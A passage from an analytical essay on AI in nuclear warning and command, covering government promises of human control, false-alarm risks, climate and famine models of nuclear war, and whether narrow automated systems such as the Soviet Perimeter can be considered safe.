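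The same Russian report, which Kimball quotes, promises strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. That promise is harder to reconcile with a system designed to work after those leaders are dead, unless oversight includes permission they gave in advance.

China long relied on retaliating after an attack had landed, so the quality of its warning software mattered less. That seems to be changing. President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system, and the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards launch on warning. There is much less evidence about the role of AI in Chinese missile warning. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* calls China's growing arsenal the most consequential development in the three-way competition, and cites research on Chinese AI for managing warships,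 which is a different task from missile warning.

North Korea comes closest to publicly promising automatic retaliation. A law of September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system over its nuclear forces. The law refers to a plan decided in advance and does not mention a computer. It probably means that officers have standing orders, as American commanders did in the Cold War, though an enemy cannot be sure. Khrushchev falsely boasted in 1959 of rockets that would fire automatically, and North Korea's promise may also be false.

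Britain, France, India, Pakistan and Israel have published little about how they automate warning or command. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Britain and France keep missile submarines at sea, so they have less need to decide within minutes whether to launch.

### What governments have promised

Most of the promises are a sentence or two long, and small differences in wording decide which steps they cover.

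| Promise | Operative words | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Warning, advice and execution |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US law, 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
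| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems | The whole chain |
| Russia, May 2026 | Human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role" | Not specified |
| United States, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Warning, advice and execution, through at least one person |

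The agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi was valuable because China joined it, but it is the narrowest of the international promises. It would still allow software to detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, and a president to approve that recommendation within a minute.

The 2022 statement covers earlier steps in the process because it includes the word "informing". A missile warning is plainly an action critical to informing a decision. The American report to the 2026 review conference keeps "informing" but replaces "all actions critical" with a human "in the loop". Read literally, the new wording would allow a single officer to pass on a computer's assessment, though it may just be a shorter way of stating the same policy.

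The American legal provision comes from Congress and concerns how AI may affect nuclear safeguards. The words Kimball quotes protect the steps after the president has decided, so they do not guard against a false warning that led to the decision. A White House framework of October 2024 went further by barring national security agencies from using AI to remove the human from critical actions that inform the president. A later administration can rewrite such a framework, which is why Kimball considers policies and executive orders inadequate.

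The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control over the whole command system and urges nuclear states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to voluntarily tell other governments how they carry out those policies.

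The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the text or abstained, which means China abstained.

The United States, Britain and France voted against a text whose preamble quotes their own promises. The American report of 2026 repeats the promise of human control, so the vote does not show that they have abandoned it. They may have objected to the word "demands", to the pressure to publish details, or to the text's coverage of the whole command system. Each of these would make the promise easier for other countries to check.

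The US vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general gives some evidence about American motives. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, but in November 2025 it voted against this one, objecting to a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under centralised control (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

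American diplomacy had already become more cautious under President Biden. A 2023 draft declaration on military AI proposed human control over nuclear decisions, but the published version omitted this. The Irregular Warfare Center says that the United States has not rescinded the declaration, but that current American AI policy does not explain how its rules apply to nuclear command.

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and Cortino and Murphy find no legal framework that obliges nuclear states to keep a human in the loop. Even a binding promise would be hard to verify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control in each other's forces. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot see whether an officer questions what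 is on the screen.

### What a person needs in order to refuse

Human control is worth little unless the person in control can say no. They need time to question the warning, data from a source other than the machine that issued it, and permission to act on their doubts.

In June 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command had some independent data but no permission to act on their doubts, so the bombers' engines started even though a person was in the loop. American launch crews today see only the order and can't see the warning that prompted it.

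Software that merges warning feeds could remove the safeguard that worked in 1980, because an officer who sees only a combined assessment has no second feed to compare it with. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says it is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders relied on AI assessments, or if AI had made events so fast that leaders needed more AI to keep up. Automation bias makes both problems worse.

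Promises not to automate the launch decision may be the least necessary ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to give up that decision, and that the real dangers are arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. If so, governments have mostly promised not to do something they had little wish to do. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that keeping AI from independently controlling nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) found that none of the main international initiatives adequately covered the risks of AI that advises people.

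Governments would have to give up more to promise leaders more time to decide. Kimball wants nuclear states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation, which would let leaders wait out a doubtful alarm. Correll opposes even a lower alert level for American land-based missiles because he believes their readiness makes an attack on the United States much less attractive. A government that needs to be able to fire within minutes will find it hard to guarantee its leaders time to think.

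### Whether better software would cut false alarms

Agahi describes three ways AI could improve warning. It could sort the growing volume of sensor data faster than people can, compare a suspicious heat signature with those of earlier launches, and monitor the sensors for odd readings caused by a failing part. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) adds possible gains in safety, planning and the prediction of maintenance needs, but puts avoiding catastrophe and preserving human judgment first.

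The benefit of faster processing could be large. Take Barrett and colleagues' formula for the chance of an unresolved alarm, e^(−w/y), and say that officers again need 3.5 minutes on average (y). If a false alarm resembles a submarine attack and leaves three minutes (w), and software adds two more, the chance falls from the first figure to the second:

e^(−3/3.5) ≈ 42%

e^(−5/3.5) ≈ 24%

Two minutes would cut the chance of an unresolved alarm by almost half, provided y stays the same. But if officers cannot tell how the software reached its conclusion, they may take longer to check it, and the benefit disappears once the average rises to about 5.8 minutes. They could also save time by not checking, which would appear as an improvement in the model.

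Past false alarms give a rough idea of what the software could catch:

- **The faulty chip of June 1980.** A program that looked for strange readings would probably have noticed missile counts jumping between 2, 200 and 2,020. So would a much simpler program, and NORAD's engineers fixed the problem without AI.
- **The sunlight of September 1983.** Comparison with real launches might have exposed the reflections. But a learning program, like Oko's programmers, may have had no earlier example to learn from.
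- **The Norwegian rocket of 1995.** Speed and altitude would not have helped, because the rocket matched a Trident missile closely in both.

Such software therefore looks most useful against equipment faults and familiar clutter, and least useful against rare events, which are what have caused false alarms in equipment that was working properly.

Reducing false alarms would help, but an alarm alone would still not be enough to trust. If software removed 90% of the false alarms in the earlier illustration, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from about 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 270. Officers would face a serious alarm about once every four years instead of several times a year, so many would finish a posting without any practice at rejecting one.

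A program that filtered both the satellite and the radar data would also add one more way for the two to err together.

The strongest objections are to general models that interpret intelligence. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, considers large language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he also argues that no current simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis. That limits what engineers can learn from testing any AI in that system. The problem is smaller for a narrow program that filters radar tracks, because they can test it on decades of real launches.

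During the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, the US military used AI to identify targets much faster. Agahi cites the 28 February strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning from conventional war about what can happen when nobody adequately checks the underlying intelligence.

AI could also add pressure without being part of the warning system. Kimball points out that if it helped one country track another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate. It would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis, even though better warning was supposed to make it more willing to wait.

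On balance, a program that removes false tracks is worth using if officers can still see the raw data and overrule it. The case for software that merges everything into one judgment is much weaker, because it puts officers further from the evidence. Neither strengthens the case for automated launch, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* called highly risky and advised against.

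### Fail-safe reviews and the limits of public evidence

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to carry out reviews that cover AI. It argues that AI casts doubt on three assumptions that earlier reviews could make: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately.

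Others propose specific measures. Kimball calls for "firebreaks", such as keeping warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority and keeping AI out of the choice of nuclear targets. He also wants nuclear states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* would add independent audits. *AI and Nuclear Command*, published in Arms Control Today in November 2026, also calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

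A physical gap between warning and launch is easy to understand and would stop a faulty program from firing missiles by itself, but a president could still believe a false warning. Reviews are better suited to that problem because they can follow a warning through every step, as the 1980 investigators did when they found that nobody at NORAD could see the messages leaving Cheyenne Mountain.

Reviewers would need access to secret information, because public documents leave out most of what matters, including current false-alarm rates, the thresholds at which software reports a missile, and what officers see when two sensors disagree. These documents describe programmes when officials ask for money or companies announce contracts, so readers may be unable to tell a cancelled project from a secret success. For systems outside the United States, they often omit even the names.

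For the same reason, the fact that published descriptions of nuclear command do not mention AI is weak evidence that the systems do not use it. A secret review could settle the question for a government, but the public would probably receive only the government's assurance. Harold Brown's assurance to President Carter after the false alarm of November 1979 held for less than four months.

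## What climate and food models say a nuclear exchange would do

Nine countries had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use, and most of the others were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. The warheads most likely to be launched after a false alarm are the 2,100 to 2,200 of these that were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of which belonged to the United States and Russia.

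The total number of nuclear warheads in the world is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The number of usable warheads grew by about 130 in a year.

The New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each on 700 missiles and bombers, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Russia said it would keep to those limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) cites an estimate of about 1,770 deployed warheads for each side. Part of the difference between that estimate and the 1,550 limit comes from the treaty's counting rules, which counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The treaty also required both sides to declare their numbers, so outside estimates have become less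 certain since it expired.

### From one side's alert missiles to a full exchange

No government has published what it would launch after a warning, so the size of a mistaken war is partly guesswork. If the alert warheads are split about evenly, one side could fire roughly 1,000 within minutes. The other side would detect a real attack and could fire about as many before the first warheads landed, or retaliate later from submarines. If both sides fired every deployed warhead, the total would be about 3,500.

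Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the evidence. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), proposes four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. The largest is close to the number that both sides' alert forces could deliver together. The National Academies consider it more likely that countries would use about half their arsenals, whereas some earlier studies assumed they would use all of them.

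The choice of targets matters as much as the number of warheads. Explosions at ground level, which an attacker would use against missile silos, throw up a lot of radioactive debris but burn few buildings. Explosions over cities kill far more people at once and start the fires that could change the climate. A leader who believes the enemy has already fired has less reason to target silos that should now be empty, but the president's prepared strike options are secret and may still include them.

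Estimates of immediate deaths in a large nuclear war run to the hundreds of millions. Lili Xia and colleagues, whose 2022 study in *Nature Food* is the main source for famine estimates, use a figure of 360 million. They assume 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each, more than all nine nuclear states together now deploy, all exploding on urban targets in the United States, Russia, China, Japan and three European countries.

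At the average of about 82,000 deaths per weapon, 1,000 warheads would kill around 80 million people and 2,000 around 160 million. These estimates are crude because the first weapons would probably hit the largest cities and kill more than the average, while any aimed at silos would kill far fewer. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist and one of Xia's co-authors, expects the explosions to kill about ten times as many people as fallout, according to *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a lecture at Stanford University. He thinks environmental damage and the breakdown of society could kill up to ten times as many again.

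### How burning cities could cool the planet

The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast wave wrecks buildings, which starts more fires in the rubble. If there is enough fuel and little wind, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire with a powerful column of rising air. The column carries up soot, the dark carbon particles left by incomplete burning.

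How long the soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain removes most particles within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, which starts at roughly 12 kilometres, there is no rain to remove them, so they can stay for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which can lift it higher.

Large wildfires have shown that smoke can climb this way. Sunlight lifted smoke from the Canadian fires of 2017 and the Australian fires of 2019–20 high into the stratosphere, and winds carried it around the world for months. Popular Science's *Recent wildfire smoke was so devastating* reports that reactive oxygen in the air broke down the Canadian smoke, so it lasted about 40% less time than researchers had first calculated. The article gives 300,000 tons as the weight of the soot from that fire, but this appears to be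 the weight of all the smoke. Xia and colleagues estimate that these fires put up between 6,000 and 20,000 tonnes of soot, thousands of times less than in the largest war scenario. The fires were therefore too small to test how soot from such a war would affect the climate.

Modellers measure the soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. In the simulations that Xia and colleagues use, 5 Tg in the stratosphere cools the world's farmland by up to 1.5°C, and 150 Tg cools it by up to 14.8°C. The cold is worst within two years and lasts for more than a decade. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, ran the 150 Tg case in a newer climate model and compared it with an older one. In both, the planet's average temperature fell by more than 8°C; during the last ice age it was about 5°C lower than now.

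The agreement between the two models is good evidence about what 150 Tg would do, but it is no evidence that a war would put that much into the upper atmosphere, because both simulations began with it already there. Researchers have also kept using the 150 Tg figure while arsenals have changed. *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict*, Robock's summary of work by his group at Rutgers University, equates it with the entire American and Russian arsenals of 2007, and 50 Tg with a third of them.

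Dividing 150 Tg of soot by 4,400 weapons gives about 34,000 tonnes per weapon. If each side fired 1,000 alert warheads at cities, this crude scaling gives a total of about 68 Tg.

A nuclear war would also damage the ozone layer and let more ultraviolet light reach the ground. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports modelling in which a fairly small war in the tropics does as much harm to ozone as a larger one between the United States and Russia. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that the smaller war would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, far fewer than the estimated deaths from famine. Ultraviolet damage to crops might matter more, but Xia and colleagues' crop model leaves it out.

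### From cooling to famine

Xia and colleagues fed the simulated weather into a model of four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat) and the simulated ocean conditions into a model of fisheries. They assumed that yields of other crops would fall by the average for these four. They then calculated how much food each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten the stored food, with no international food trade.

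| Soot | Weapons on cities | Immediate deaths | Change in food calories, livestock kept as now | Change in food calories, half of feed grain eaten by people | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | −8% | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | −24% | −6% | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | −33% | −17% | 1.4 billion |
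| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | −42% | −28% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | −49% | −37% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | −81% | −77% | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. The last column assumes that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals, and that each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day and everyone else nothing. That allocation gives the fewest deaths possible without trade. The model uses the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, so the worst case leaves 80% of humanity without food.

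In the top row, 255 million people starve even though the world has 14% more food than usual, because of the ban on trade. Xia and colleagues calculate that if trade stopped in a normal year with no war, countries could feed only 94.8% of their people from their own harvests. About 350 million people would have no food, which is more than in the 5 Tg war, where people eat some of the grain normally fed to animals. The deaths in that row therefore reflect dependence on imports much more than the effects of soot.

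Trade matters a great deal in the middle rows too. If countries shared food equally, wasted none at home and gave people all the grain now fed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even at 47 Tg. The same harvest could lead to anywhere from 2.5 billion deaths to, in principle, none. Neither extreme is likely. Exporters usually restrict sales when harvests fail, and the worst losses would be in big exporters such as Russia and the United States, but a complete and permanent halt to trade is a strong assumption.

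With 150 Tg of soot, sharing food could no longer save everyone. Crop production would fall by around 90% in the third and fourth years, and killing livestock or ending food waste would make little difference.

The cold is worst far from the equator, so a country that stayed out of the war could lose more food than the ones that fought it. If a war between India and Pakistan produces 27 Tg of soot and farmers keep their livestock, India's food supply falls by 2% and Russia's by 83%. These figures cover only the effects of soot, not the destruction of India's roads, ports and cities.

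Other omissions push the estimates in both directions. The model leaves out farmers switching to hardier crops, greenhouses, and large-scale production of seaweed, mushrooms or protein grown from bacteria. Any of these could save lives, though Xia and colleagues doubt that people could make all the changes in time for the second year. The model also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and damage to the roads that carry food. After a war that destroyed hundreds of cities, these problems would probably be severe and would make most of the adaptations harder.

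### The dispute over how much soot would rise

All these results depend on soot reaching the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, found that very little of it would. They used a scenario that Robock's group had used before, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. Robock's group had started its simulation with the soot already high in the atmosphere. The Los Alamos team simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, then put the result into a climate model. The simulated cooling was small, brief and mostly near the Arctic, and there was no nuclear winter.

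Robock and two colleagues objected that this fire was too weak. The Los Alamos team had modelled its city on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn per square metre than the centre of Karachi or Mumbai. The three critics also thought the wind was too strong for a firestorm to form and the simulation was too short. Finally, they criticised the simulation for leaving out latent heat, which water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. This heat can keep smoke rising after the fire's own heat has faded.

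In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team reran its fire simulation with more fuel, including amounts at which firestorms are thought possible, and still found little extra soot at high altitude. The simulated ground-level wind was 2.4 metres per second, below the usual maximum for a firestorm. But the team agreed that accounting for latent heat would take more work.

Latent heat, which is released when moisture condenses, strongly affects how high firestorm smoke rises. Tarshish and Romps (2022) calculated that a dry column of smoke would have to be at least 60°C warmer than its surroundings at the top of the lowest layer of air to stay buoyant up to the stratosphere. In their simulations, dry firestorms reached at most half that temperature difference. When they added moisture, the smoke reached the stratosphere. Their paper, *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes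 to Reach the Stratosphere*, concludes that earlier work without moisture may not apply to real firestorms.

This is the most serious criticism of the Los Alamos result, and adding fuel to a dry simulation does not answer it. However, moisture also makes rain, which washes soot out of the plume as it rises, so a plume could reach the stratosphere after losing much of its soot. The National Academies call this removal a major unknown.

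The only real nuclear firestorm was at Hiroshima. *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail* (Starr, 2026) describes how Romps and colleagues drew new evidence about it from the log of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the bomb. The navigator wrote "CLOUD GONE" 97 minutes after the explosion, when the aircraft was about 757 kilometres away at an altitude of 7.44 kilometres. According to a military memo, the crew lost sight of the cloud because of haze, not the curve of the Earth, so the top of the cloud must still have been above the horizon.

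The minimum height follows from geometry. If light travelled in straight lines, the cloud top would have to be at least

(D − √(2Rh))² / 2R

where D is the distance to the city, h is the height of the aircraft and R is the radius of the Earth, 6,371 kilometres. This comes to about 16 kilometres. But air bends light slightly around the Earth, which would have let the crew see a lower cloud. Romps and colleagues reconstructed the weather of that day to allow for this, ran 100,000 simulations to cover the uncertainties, and concluded with 95% confidence that the smoke rose to at least 11.3 kilometres.

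That height is in the upper troposphere, so the log does not prove that soot entered the stratosphere, and it does not show how much soot was in the cloud. But if the memo was right about the haze, it is hard to argue that city smoke stays near the ground. The bomb on Nagasaki three days later caused no firestorm, which is a reason to doubt models in which every weapon starts one.

A third group, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also combined a model of fire plumes with a global climate model, in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a forum essay that compares the three groups, reports that Livermore took no position on whether firestorms would form but found a significant chance that soot would rise high if they did. The essay concludes that the groups differ mainly over whether firestorms form, but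 how the models treat moisture seems at least as important. The Los Alamos reply included fires with enough fuel for a firestorm, and the soot still stayed low.

### How errors build up along the chain

The National Academies' committee did not settle the dispute. It ran no models and gave no estimate of cooling or deaths for any of its four scenarios. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) describes scientists as still divided after the report. According to ExchangeMonitor, committee members told researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the full range of possible outcomes.

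The committee's overarching finding is that researchers have done too little modelling, have not organised it well enough and have not tested their models comprehensively. It also warns that uncertainty accumulates along the chain, because each step adds its own. The amount of soot in the stratosphere is roughly a product of five quantities:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share that reaches the stratosphere

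The committee found that all of these are poorly known for modern cities. Concrete and steel have replaced much of the wood that burned in 1945, but buildings now hold more plastic, which gives off a lot of soot. Nobody knows how well rubble burns, or whether firefighters could help.

Suppose, as an illustration, that each of the five could easily be half or double the best estimate. If the errors were all in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 32. If they were independent, some would cancel out, and the typical error would be a factor of about 4.7:

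2^√5 ≈ 4.7

An error of that size could mean 32 Tg of soot instead of 150 Tg. In Xia and colleagues' table, that would reduce the number of people without food from more than five billion to somewhat under two billion.

The later steps are uncertain too. The committee noted that work on the oceans relies on a single model of the Earth system and that few models of sudden cooling exist. It recommended that several groups run the same scenarios and compare results, as climate scientists do for global warming. Until they do, the 150 Tg case is best read as what could happen if a very large war hit cities and most of the disputed quantities turned out badly. It is a weak guide to what a mistaken launch would most likely cause. Still, none of the critics has shown that a war with thousands of warheads would be safe for the climate, and the Los Alamos study covered a war with a hundred small ones.

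### What it would mean to end civilization

People use "the end of civilization" for at least three outcomes: the death of billions, human extinction, and a collapse in which most of the world loses, for generations, the governments, trade and industry that keep large populations alive. Claims about each outcome need different evidence, and a war could kill billions without causing collapse or extinction.

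The evidence is strongest for deaths in the tens or hundreds of millions. A large attack on cities would kill that many people even if no soot reached the stratosphere, and this estimate depends only on well-understood effects of blast and heat. Deaths would reach the billions only if the soot rose, harvests failed and trade broke down. That is plausible for a war between the United States and Russia, but the estimate comes from models that share many assumptions.

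Researchers have done hardly any modelling of collapse. Xia and colleagues assume that food trade ends, which would be part of a collapse, but they also assume that governments stay orderly enough to ration all food. The National Academies describe how failures could spread through supply chains, finance and communications, but say that human behaviour makes the outcome very hard to predict. The eruptions of Laki in 1783 and Tambora in 1815 offer a weak comparison. They cooled the climate and brought famine and political unrest, and societies survived them. But they caused much less cooling than the large war scenarios, and they did not destroy capital cities as a nuclear war could.

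In the worst case, at 150 Tg, the United States, Russia and China each lose their largest cities and about 99% of their food supply, and their collapse as states seems close to certain. Australia does much better because its wheat holds up in the simulated climate, and New Zealand also suffers less than most. Climate models cannot show whether these two remote countries could keep an industrial society going with food, an influx of refugees and no foreign suppliers of fuel or machinery. If they could not, civilization in the sense used here would have ended, though a great many people would still be alive.

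Extinction has the least support. Toon compares nuclear winter with the aftermath of the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago and wiped out about 75% of known species, but he describes that event as more extreme. In Xia and colleagues' worst case, there is enough food for about 1.4 billion people. For extinction to follow, something else would have to kill the survivors everywhere, including where there is the most food. Disease and fighting over what was left, which the food model doesn't include, would kill many of them, but neither has an obvious way to reach every group of survivors on every continent.

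## Whether narrowness makes a system safe

A nuclear attack would burn cities and cause harvests to fail in the same way whether a president, a bunker crew or a circuit ordered the launch. Yet proposals for governing AI often start from the machine's abilities rather than the harm it could cause. The physicist Anthony Aguirre made a detailed proposal of this kind in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. He thinks the greatest danger lies where high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence meet. An automatic retaliation system is a hard test of his criterion because it has only high autonomy.

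### What Aguirre proposes

Aguirre wants to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that combines all three properties at or above the level of top human experts. In the appendices to *Keep the Future Human*, he gives a test for each property:

- **Strong autonomy.** The system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots pass, but image classifiers do not.
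- **Strong generality.** The system has a wide scope, does things nobody specifically trained it to do, and can learn new tasks. The language model GPT-4 passes. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not.
- **Strong intelligence.** The system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold passes and the voice assistant Siri does not.

The more strong properties a system has, the more requirements its developers must meet. Aguirre would also ban any model above a cap on computing power until governments agreed to lift it.

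| Strong properties | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Depends on "risk and use"; possibly a safety case approved by national authorities |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case that limits the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
| Three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Stronger guarantees, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |

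In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre writes that systems with two of the properties carry "higher risk" than those with one and "will require major efforts to manage". He calls systems with a single property the "least problematic", and gives as examples a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. He does not consider even these inherently safe, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

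His liability rules are more lenient. *How to not build AGI* proposes strict liability for systems with all three properties, so their developers would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they were at fault. The developer of a system that lacked one property could claim a "safe harbor" and face only ordinary liability. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would keep its current regulation. Systems that lack two of the properties are "yet more manageable", and their developers could claim the safe harbor more easily.

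Aguirre makes an exception for some especially risky uses, but only in a footnote. He says they should bring more scrutiny, and that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier "even if narrow and passive". The footnote does not mention nuclear weapons. Elsewhere he warns that any AI in weapons or command systems must be trustworthy and secure, and says that current AI is neither.

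Aguirre therefore does not endorse the simplified claim that narrow AI is safe. But he sorts systems by their abilities before he considers their use, and this order matters a great deal for nuclear forces.

### Scoring the four cases

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers a finer scale of autonomy, from 0 for a system that acts only as its user dictates to 5 for one that performs every task without oversight. The table combines this scale with Aguirre's tests. The scores are judgments, because neither scheme was designed for Cold War electronics.

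| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Autonomy level, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD's computers, 1979–80 | Weak: they forwarded warnings, and people decided what to do | Almost none | Weak | 1 or 2 |
| Oko, 1983 | Weak: it alerted the General Staff, and people assessed the alarm | Almost none | Weak | 1 or 2 |
| Perimeter as apparently deployed | Medium: it did everything except decide to launch | Almost none | Almost none | 3 |
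| Perimeter in its rejected automatic form | Strong: once on, it needed nobody | Almost none | Almost none | 4 |

The intelligence scores are the easiest to dispute. Aguirre's test measures what a system does best, and NORAD's computers could calculate where a missile would land faster than any officer. But by that standard, a pocket calculator is highly intelligent too. The task that matters here is telling an attack from a false alarm, and officers did this better than the machines in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

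The automatic Perimeter would have assembled an order, fired a rocket and launched missiles from silos whose crews had no part in the decision. Someone might still score its autonomy as "weak" because launching is a single simple act, but that score would put the system in Aguirre's lowest tier, where he sets no requirements.

With strong autonomy, the automatic Perimeter moves up one tier, to the same tier as the auction bot. A developer would need no permission to build it, and whether its use required approval would depend on how officials interpret the words "risk and use". It would also qualify for the liability safe harbor on three grounds, because it is narrow, weak and uses very little computing power. To claim the third ground, a developer has to supply only credible estimates of the computing power used.

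Liability would make no practical difference here, because governments build launch systems and a court could do little after a nuclear war. Aguirre himself says that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm to the public, and notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts military systems. The scoring is still useful because it shows how a doomsday machine would be classified by its abilities, without considering its purpose.

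### The counterexample, premise by premise

Written out as premises, the argument against relying on narrowness is short:

1. Engineers could build a system that launches nuclear missiles with no further human act once someone has switched it on.
2. That system would have strong autonomy but almost no generality or intelligence.
3. It could launch when there had been no attack, or none that justified retaliation.
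4. That launch could start a war that ended civilization.
5. Therefore, a system that lacks two of Aguirre's three properties could end civilization.

Engineers could almost certainly build an automatic retaliation system. The Soviet Union tested almost the whole chain in November 1984, and making Perimeter automatic would have meant removing a step. There is also little doubt about the low scores for generality and intelligence, because a set of light, shock and radiation sensors is neither clever nor adaptable.

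The claim that such a system could launch by mistake rests on an analysis of the design, since no such system has ever been in service as far as anyone knows. One accidental nuclear explosion might have been enough to trigger one, depending on a threshold that nobody has published. The analysis shows that a mistaken launch was possible, but not that it was probable.

A mistaken launch might also have been larger than the retaliation the planners intended. They built Perimeter to fire whatever missiles survived an American attack. Without an attack, nearly every missile that received the order would have been in working condition. American satellites and radars would then have detected real launches, so the two-sensor rule would have confirmed a Soviet attack instead of exposing an error.

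The premise about civilization is the weakest. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate human extinction, irreversible collapse and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, and they argue that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not support the remaining steps. By that standard, the argument easily establishes that a narrow machine could kill hundreds of millions of people. Whether it could end civilization depends on whether the disputed climate and food models are right and on how societies would cope afterwards, which is even less certain. The argument gives very little support to the claim that a narrow machine could cause human extinction.

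The claim that a narrow system could cause hundreds of millions of deaths is enough to refute the idea that narrow systems are safe. Contradicting Aguirre requires the more doubtful claim that such a system could end civilization, because his main concern is threats on that scale. Sienicki and Sienicki take a similar but more cautious view, writing that limited systems can create difficult control problems when people connect them to consequential decisions.

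### Whether the weapons are the real danger

An obvious reply is that nuclear weapons would do the killing and the software is incidental. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, developed this idea at length in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), before language models became popular. He distinguishes a "central system", which has some degree of intelligence, from the "peripheral systems" (this history's "actuators") through which it affects the world. An intelligence needs peripheral systems to harm anyone. But an asteroid, which has no intelligence, can wipe out species, and snakes, he points out, have tiny brains and kill about a hundred thousand people a year.

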